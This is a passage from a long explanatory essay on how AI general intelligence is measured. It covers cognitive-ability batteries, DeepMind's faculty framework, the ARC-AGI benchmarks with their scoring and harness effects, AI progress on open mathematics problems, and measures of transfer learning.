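Their main example involves the context window, the amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. If the window is large enough, a programmer can load an entire codebase and the notes of the last ten meetings into it, and the model will answer as though it remembered them. But the model hasn't stored any of this, so somebody has to load it all again for the next session. In CHC terms, the model is using a huge working memory in place of long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload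 the model's attention, and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that long-term memory might instead be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

Their other example is search. Developers commonly build in a search tool so that a model that often misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues think the tool hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own past interactions that it can update as circumstances change.

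People also rely on diaries and reference books, and nobody thinks less of their intelligence for it. If a system writes a user's grocery list to a file and reads it back the next day, it has done what one of the battery's memory items requires, and it seems harsh to refuse it the marks because of its method. A better reason for caution is that a substitute may stop working when the task gets harder. An employee who keeps a diary also gets better at the job over the months, in ways the diary doesn't record. Testers could check this by extending a task from an hour to several weeks and recording both the results and the cost. If a system with a file of notes kept pace with a person over that time, "contortion" would still describe its design but would no longer indicate a weakness in its ability.

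### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's work on measuring breadth began with a grid in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023). *Levels of AGI* separates performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do. The grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, and its rows are ascending levels of performance. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

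The grid resolves some of the confusion about chess computers by classing Deep Blue as a virtuoso but narrow system. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as general, at the emerging level, and considered no system of the time both competent and general. They compared systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's English writing against that of fluent, literate adults.

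As Burnell and colleagues describe it, the grid treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, and requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general. It did not come with a set of tests, so anyone placing a new system on it had to choose the tasks. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg from the earlier team, set out to fill that gap in March 2026.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

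Their framework also has ten headings, which they call cognitive faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, or taking in information from the senses or from text;
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back an impulse and changing approach.

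The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several of the basic faculties at once.

The detailed list includes some abilities that people rarely notice in themselves. Under memory, for example, it includes remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop. It also includes forgetting, because a memory that never discards wrong or outdated information becomes less useful. Social cognition is a separate faculty in this list, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues divide social skills among knowledge, vision and reasoning.

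To evaluate a system, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults and plot where the system falls among them on each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score by itself. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.

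Burnell and colleagues also want testers to keep the tasks private, because a system that has seen the solutions can succeed without the ability being tested. Another argument for privacy comes from a game-theoretic analysis, summarized in AI Evaluation Digest, in which randomized private tests push developers to improve their systems broadly, while public leaderboards reward preparation for the test.

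A system's score for a faculty is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. A system that does better than 620 out of 1,000 people on memory is at the 62nd percentile for memory. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and one that is above the median on all ten to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best individual score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

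Few people would meet the standard of scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on the others, so the actual share is higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven.

The three profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems. The researchers considered existing benchmarks insufficient for profiling real systems, with large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition in particular. Many of the better benchmarks are also fully public.

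### What the Kaggle contest produced

To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Between 17 March and 16 April 2026, entrants could submit new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The $200,000 prize fund included two $10,000 prizes for each ability and four $25,000 grand prizes.

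*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is a prize winner's account of Turn Bench, a set of simple games that change partway through, which won one of the prizes for executive functions. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal then changes. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and then that it had to finish what it had started.

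In the battle games, the player has to discover which creature is strong against which. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model found the best match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns confirming that the others were worse. By the time it committed to its choice, the rules had reversed. All five people who tried the games found them trivial.

The same designer also considered how to measure metacognition. Asking a model how confident it is may reveal little, because the stated number need not affect what the model does next. A bet might be more informative. A rational player would accept a bet that wins $1 for a correct answer and loses $4 for a wrong one only if it thought the answer was at least 80% likely to be correct, since at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × $1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × $4).

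Other entrants chose tasks closer to office work. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry on executive functions in which models draw up staff schedules that are judged against a provably optimal one. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) presents a Kaggle benchmark that compares models' confidence with their correctness in five ways, and warns in the subtitle that it is not a validated scale of metacognition.

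The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an internet forum that AI had written another winning entry, but it gives no other evidence, so the complaint is hard to assess.

The contest therefore produced new tests, but it did not require profiles of real systems. Such profiles would need the winning tests, tests of the other five faculties, and a large, representative sample of adults to take them all, whereas Turn Bench had only five volunteers.

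### How the two batteries differ

The two teams compare machines with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults, while Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks, many of which come from school exams and AI datasets. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take it, most of whom chose to study the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything in the battery, not just somebody with a degree. Many well-educated adults would score lower, though nobody can say how much lower without testing them. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, including this battery, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, and they seem right.

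Speed is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and many human intelligence tests measure it too. Without it, GPT-5's score would be 54 out of 90, or 60%. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it for every task, since a driverless car has to identify a hazard in time, and a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Their approach makes more sense for machines because a model, unlike a person, can often be moved to faster hardware, and that need not change which problems it can solve.

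Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and touch. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, but leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature for later versions. So neither battery would be enough to show that a robot could pass Wozniak's coffee test.

Neither team treats creativity as a separate ability. Burnell and colleagues explain that people commonly expect creative work to be both new and good, and that judgements of what is good are subjective and vary by field. They instead test some of what creativity requires, such as the ability to produce many different ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues test similar abilities with their fluency items, including the one about uses for a pencil. A long list of uses does not show that any of them is worth pursuing, so a system could do well on both batteries without ever having a valuable original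 idea.

The sharpest disagreement is over what to test. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including any tools its developer has built in, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a bare model's score would be weak evidence about the product that people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

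Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools. They switch off search for some tasks and regard heavy reliance on it as a contortion. The two approaches could give opposite results for the system that keeps a file of notes. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, so they could credit this one with memory if it remembered as much as people do.

### Whether human tests measure the same ability in a machine

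The most serious objection to both batteries is Davis's point about construct validity, that tests made for people assume the test-taker has a human mind. A person without pen and paper can repeat seven digits backwards only by holding them in mind, but a program might write them to a file. The evidence for CHC also consists of correlations between people's scores, which cannot show that a machine's abilities divide in the same way.

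GPT-4, for example, got full marks for writing essays but zero for letter tasks, such as counting the letter t in "tennessee". This combination would be bizarre in a person. But before a language model receives text, software cuts it into chunks, often whole words or parts of words, rather than individual letters. Burnell and colleagues connect models' difficulties with spelling to this step. The letter tasks are supposed to measure a basic reading skill, but for GPT-4 they probably measured a side effect of how the model receives text.

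AI Evaluation Digest reports a study of personality questionnaires in which 81% to 90% of the apparent personality of leading models came from response bias, such as a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. In people the share was 9% to 16%. A test can therefore work reasonably well on people but measure mostly something else in a machine, and the final score won't reveal the difference. The finding does not transfer directly to tests of ability, where answers are right or wrong and a habit of agreeing earns few marks.

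Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that humans are the only example of general intelligence, so any test has to start from them. Testing narrow abilities directly and rewording the questions should also make it harder for a system to succeed without using the ability being tested. This defence is fair under their own definition. If AGI means matching the abilities of a well-educated adult, a system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation falls short, whatever the reason. The defence is weaker when a system passes, because a correct answer does not show whether the system used the ability the question was meant to test.

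Burnell and colleagues expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in any profile, along with poor tasks and the fact that AI systems tend to give very different answers when they repeat a task. They also say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

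Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to success at work. Turn Bench's designer points out that there is little such evidence for language models, and admits to having no proof that a good score in the games carries over to real tasks. The designer also worries that a score depends as much on how well the prompt brings out an ability as on the ability itself. Until someone shows that a machine's score for planning, for example, predicts how well it plans elsewhere, it is only a hypothesis that the test measures planning.

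### Gaps inside a battery and learning outside it

A battery is good at finding gaps. From GPT-5's zero for memory storage, developers and users learned of a specific weakness that they would not have learned about from its results in mathematics. A low score needs checking, as the letter tasks show, but a tester can change the format and see whether the weakness remains.

High scores are harder to interpret, and a long list of subject headings can make a test look broader than it is. A Google DeepMind analysis described in AI Evaluation Digest found about 740 near-duplicate questions in MMLU, a widely used exam covering dozens of subjects. "Clinical knowledge" and "college medicine" had 78 questions in common, so a model that does well in both has shown less breadth than the two labels suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues' general knowledge test samples a handful of school subjects, so a system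 could pass it even if it couldn't answer any questions about plumbing or contract law.

A battery also cannot show how a system would handle kinds of task it does not include. Developers could reach 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery by working through the ten abilities one at a time, using the profile to decide where to start. Private tasks make this harder but do not prevent it, because Burnell and colleagues have published the list of faculties and detailed descriptions of the abilities within each. Both batteries test learning to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system retains new information, and Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, from forming concepts to picking up a skill by watching somebody else. A system could still manage all of these in the forms its developers expected and fail at a game or trade that nobody had thought to include.

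## Novelty and efficiency: tests on unfamiliar tasks

To see how a system handles a task that nobody prepared it for, testers have to invent one and keep it out of the training data. Chollet has been trying to do this since 2019 with the ARC-AGI series, which now has three versions. Each was very hard for AI at first, but each stayed hard for less time than the one before, about six months for the third. This could mean that AI systems have become good at handling novelty, or that the tests became familiar to them, and there is evidence for both.

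### Keeping a test unfamiliar

A task in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each task has its own rule, so memorizing one answer doesn't help with the next.

The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions about the world that people don't need to learn at school. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists these assumptions: objects persist and can collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. ARC-AGI-3 avoids words, numbers and even conventions such as green meaning "go", so even very extensive reading should give a system little advantage.

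ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks that it has not published. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set. These models run on their developers' servers, so the tasks could leak. It reserves a fully private set for its competitions.

The designers also have to show that a task is unfamiliar and not simply impossible. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that between them they solved every task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 people tested it, and at least two solved each task. The average person scored only 66%, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of a test means that somebody can solve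 each task, not that a typical person can solve them all.

### How models absorbed the format

Keeping the tasks secret protects the answers, but developers can still train models on the same type of task. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes an easy method. A developer has a model write new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program can verify, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. This can produce millions of puzzles. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, the model will have practised something close to each private task.

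ARC Prize found a sign of such familiarity when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files store each grid as numbers, and ARC-AGI uses a fixed colour for each number. The prompt contained the numbers but no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses.

Nobody could deduce that colour code from the numbers, so Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material. The model need not have seen any private task, because the public puzzles have been online for years and it could have learned the colours from people discussing them. ARC Prize believes that developers' training covered the puzzle format densely, "either incidentally or intentionally". The colour code supports only part of that belief, but it does show that the format was no longer new to Gemini 3.

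Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model that small can't store much other knowledge, so a system can be fairly good at these puzzles without general ability. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Some models that do well on the grid puzzles do badly on the newer test. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the first two scores reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, one would expect the third to be higher. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and a long memory, and its scoring is much harsher.

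### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that its designers call environments. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. A player pressing keys at random will occasionally pass the first level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

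ARC Prize set up its own game studio to make these environments, and the designers had to avoid resembling existing video games or each other's work. As a practical check, they considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, if the shortest solution to each game is 200 lines long, a single 200-line program that solves both would suggest that the games are too alike.

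This check is lenient. At those lengths, two games fail it only if the second needs almost no code of its own. Two games that share 80% of their solution would need a combined program of about 240 lines and would pass. The check catches near-copies, but any further variety depends on the designers' judgement.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics to make practising on the public games less useful.

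Before choosing the final games, ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten people completed every level. Many of the games were solved by six or more people.

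### Scoring by the number of moves

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few moves a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The AI's score for the level is:

(human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

Because of the squaring, an AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the baseline on a level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. The overall score is the average over all games.

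Suppose people need 10 actions for each of five levels, while an AI takes 10, 12, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth:

| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Percentage points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 69% | 2/15 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 6% | 4/15 | 1.7 |
| 5 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0 |

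The AI completed four of the five levels but scored about 23%. If it had matched people on those four, it would have scored 67%. Completing the last level in 40 actions would have added just two points.

A model that completed every level of every game, but took 3.6 times as many actions as people, would therefore score about 7.8%. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took that score to mean that a model solves fewer than one in ten of the games, which may be true but doesn't follow from the score alone.

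An AI earns extra credit on a level if it needs fewer actions than people. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* report caps a level's score at 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15 and would allow about 132%. Each game's score is capped at 100%, but extra credit on one level can still offset an inefficient level in the same game, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the AI was more efficient than people on every level.

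The baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A system could therefore score well below 100% and still do better than most people.

### From under 1% to 100%

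When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best result among leading commercial models. Newer models did no better that spring. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually identified what a key did but had trouble turning this into a rule about how the game worked. They also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite a false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model stuck to a version of that theory and never recovered.

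GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of OpenAI's July model, raised the score to 7.8% and was the first leading model to complete a whole game. According to Alberto, ARC Prize attributed this to the model orienting itself correctly in a new environment. When it lost, it generally understood the scene but could not combine what it had learned into a long enough plan. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

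GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize tested it both with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and with a provider adapter, which uses the memory features that the model's own developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results, and Faisal reports standard scores for the models that came later:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
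|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't label the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably an adapter, because the model's score on the standard harness is lower. With adapters, the leading models now score so close to 100% that the test barely distinguishes them. The test still distinguishes them on the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra scores higher with adapters.

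It is unclear how much of this rise reflects better handling of novelty, because by September developers had had six months to study the finished test. They could have trained their models on thousands of similar games, much as ARC Prize thinks happened with the grid puzzles. Outsiders can't rule this out because they can't inspect a commercial model's training data. If a task counts as novel only when the developers are also unprepared for it, the March scores are the best evidence in the table.

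But Astra's play suggests it did more than recall practice games. It kept notes in a compact algebra of its own that recorded the length of each mechanism on the screen and the order in which to extend or retract them. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Practice on similar games might teach a model to work this way, but the model would still have to discover each private game's rules for itself.

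### Why the harness makes such a difference

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found two problems with how the standard harness handled memory. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of past actions and the brief notes the model had written alongside them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out its plans again after each action, sometimes from an incomplete record.

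OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The model's weights were the same in both runs.

For Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. If "none" means there is no hidden reasoning to retain, most of the gain at that setting must come from how the adapter manages the game's history.

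The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July, saying that using one setup for all providers keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

The adapter seems the better guide to how well a system handles unfamiliar games. It contains no advice about the games. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody would call a test of human intelligence fair if it took that away. The standard harness is better for following progress over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, and several reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement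 in two months.

People also design harnesses around particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers deserve part of the credit for the 97.1%, just as Deep Blue's engineers deserved part of the credit for its victories. A harness that only restores a model's memory doesn't raise this problem.

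### Several kinds of efficiency

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems, even after learning to complete the games, would need many more actions than people. It now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

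Astra was much less efficient with money. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each completed game. They attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78, or nearly $18 if they completed the game. On these figures, Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person.

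The comparison slightly understates the human cost, because many of the human attempts failed. If half of them succeeded, each solved game would have cost about $31, still only a tenth of Astra's cost. The result also depends on which costs are counted. A tester's fee pays mostly for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

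The *ARC-AGI-3* report presents the number of actions as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk. The number of actions reflects how much experience of the game a player needed and how often the player risked a serious mistake. It can't measure computation, because reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so a model could calculate for a week before each key press without changing its score.

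More reasoning can also make a run cheaper. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, at a cost of $49,791, and 62.7% with maximum reasoning, at a cost of $26,098. Presumably it needed fewer moves when it planned them better, and each move costs money because the model has to process the game state again.

The ARC Prize competition shows how little computation an agent can need for unfamiliar tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model that ran for nine hours on one GPU, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed or ruled out. To fit the model onto the hardware, the entry's developers removed parts of it and stored much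 of the rest at very low precision. The entry needed very little computation during the test but a lot of expert work beforehand, all of it for this one competition, whereas Astra's developer had built a general product.

None of these figures includes what a system learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count against it. A model may have seen millions of games before its first ARC-AGI-3 level. The human testers had prior experience too, since many adults have played video games for years, but no person has had nearly that much practice. Astra needs little experience to learn a new game, but no ARC-AGI score measures how much experience it took to produce a system that can do this.

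### Problems that nobody had solved

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that untrained people complete in ten minutes. Roughly, the conjecture is that if removing any one link would not split a network, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. The harness explains some of the low score, but even with its memory restored, Sol scored lower on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

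An open problem is novel in a way that no designed test can be, because nobody has a solution that could leak or that a developer could train a model on.

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines when their AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Probably the most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

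The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. For 42% of the results, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

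Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, so the figures don't support the suspicion that the AI mainly disproved conjectures by checking cases until it found an exception. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 papers with clever new ideas, though he knows of no direct practical use for any of them.

*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls progress on existing lists of open problems a crude measure of mathematical discovery. A problem may also be listed as open only because the keeper of the list doesn't know the answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that people had solved some of them years earlier. A model that finds a forgotten proof has done something useful, but it has not solved a novel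 problem. This objection is much weaker for famous problems, because mathematicians would have noticed an existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example.

Success rates also depend on which problems a company chooses. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems in October, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so it is hard to judge how much guidance the model received on the others.

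In research mathematics, Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures would raise this about elevenfold, to between roughly $1,000 and $11,000 per solved problem. That is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months, and many of these problems had gone unsolved for years despite attempts by several mathematicians. In the same autumn, then, AI was around 20 times as expensive as people at simple games but far cheaper at research mathematics, so whether it is more efficient than people depends on the task.

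The two kinds of novelty are evidence of different abilities. In mathematics, the answers were new, but a model could draw on centuries of published work and check each proof exactly. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argued in March that reasoning models do well when they have enough knowledge of the field and precise feedback, and mathematics provides both. ARC-AGI-3 removes most of the useful knowledge and makes the player learn from scratch, but its worlds are tiny, follow fixed rules, and have solutions their designers know. Success at the games shows fast learning on a small scale, while success in mathematics shows that a system can go beyond what any person knows, at least in a subject where it is already expert and can recognize a right answer.

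### Inventions without exact feedback

Much scientific work lacks the exact feedback of mathematics. An experiment may take days, its result may be partly luck, and a promising idea may fail only because somebody implemented it badly. Inventing a better way to train AI models is one example. Testers could ask a model to find a training method as good as one that human researchers recently discovered and the model has not seen.

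Such a test would fall between a puzzle and an open problem. A good answer would exist, so testers could measure how close a system came to it, but the system couldn't have learned it in training. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60 and the system's method raised it to 52, the system would achieve 20% of the human gain.

A low result would be hard to interpret by itself, because the model might have devised a poor method or implemented a good one badly. To find out which, testers could describe the human method to a second model and see whether it can make it work.

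The test would also soon become outdated, because a human discovery can serve as a hidden answer only until a new generation of models is trained on text about it. An open problem stays useful until somebody solves it.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. Such tasks will be harder to score than a game. Scoring in ARC-AGI-3 can rely on counting moves towards a goal that its designers chose, but a good invention may be one that the test's designers had not thought of.

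## Transfer: whether learning one task helps with another

GPT-6 Astra learned new ARC-AGI-3 games in few moves, but its scores don't show whether earlier learning, in mathematics for example, made it quicker. Testers can measure breadth by checking what a system can do now, but to measure transfer they need to compare how well two learners do on task B when the only difference between them is that one trained on task A first.

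Language models make this comparison difficult because their training data is so large that it may have covered both tasks. If a model is good at contract law and at chess problems, it may have learned each from separate texts. A developer could produce a very broad system by training it on one subject after another, even if no subject helped with the next. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues complained that most tests since Turing's measure performance at a single moment, although adaptive systems are distinctive because they change. They wanted evaluators to measure how fast a system learns, what it retains and transfers, and how far new learning interferes with old.

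### Measures of transfer

Suppose two copies of a system practise task B for four weeks, and one of them has already trained on task A. Their scores out of 100 might be:

| | Trained on A first | Never trained on A |
|---|---|---|
| B before any practice | 30 | 10 |
| B after 1 week | 60 | 35 |
| B after 2 weeks | 70 | 60 |
| B after 4 weeks | 76 | 75 |
| A before learning B | 80 | – |
| A after learning B | 74 | – |

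The *head start* is the difference before any practice on B, here 30 − 10 = 20 points. The *final gain* is the difference at the end of practice, here 76 − 75 = 1 point. The *learning time saved* depends on the target score. For a target of 60, it is one week, because the copy that trained on A gets there in one week instead of two. Training on A therefore helped a lot early in practice on B but hardly at all by the end. If training on A took two weeks, learning A only to reach 60 on B would have taken a week longer than practicing B alone.

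In continual learning, where a system learns a sequence of tasks, *forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on a later task, and *backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on an earlier task. *LifeMem* (2026) defines backward transfer as the score on a task after the whole sequence minus the score just after learning that task. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) also measures forgetting, which is the drop from the system's best score on a task to its final score. If a system scores 80 on task A just after learning it, 85 after learning B and 78 after learning C, its backward transfer on A is −2 but its forgetting is 7. For agents, *PATH-Bench* (2026) repeats one probe task at intervals between other tasks and doesn't let the agent learn from the probe.

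### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then often train it further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer.

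Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model from Alibaba, and trained copies of it on mathematics problems alone. They then gave each copy four benchmarks in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning, such as coding and planning, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The average scores were:

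| | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

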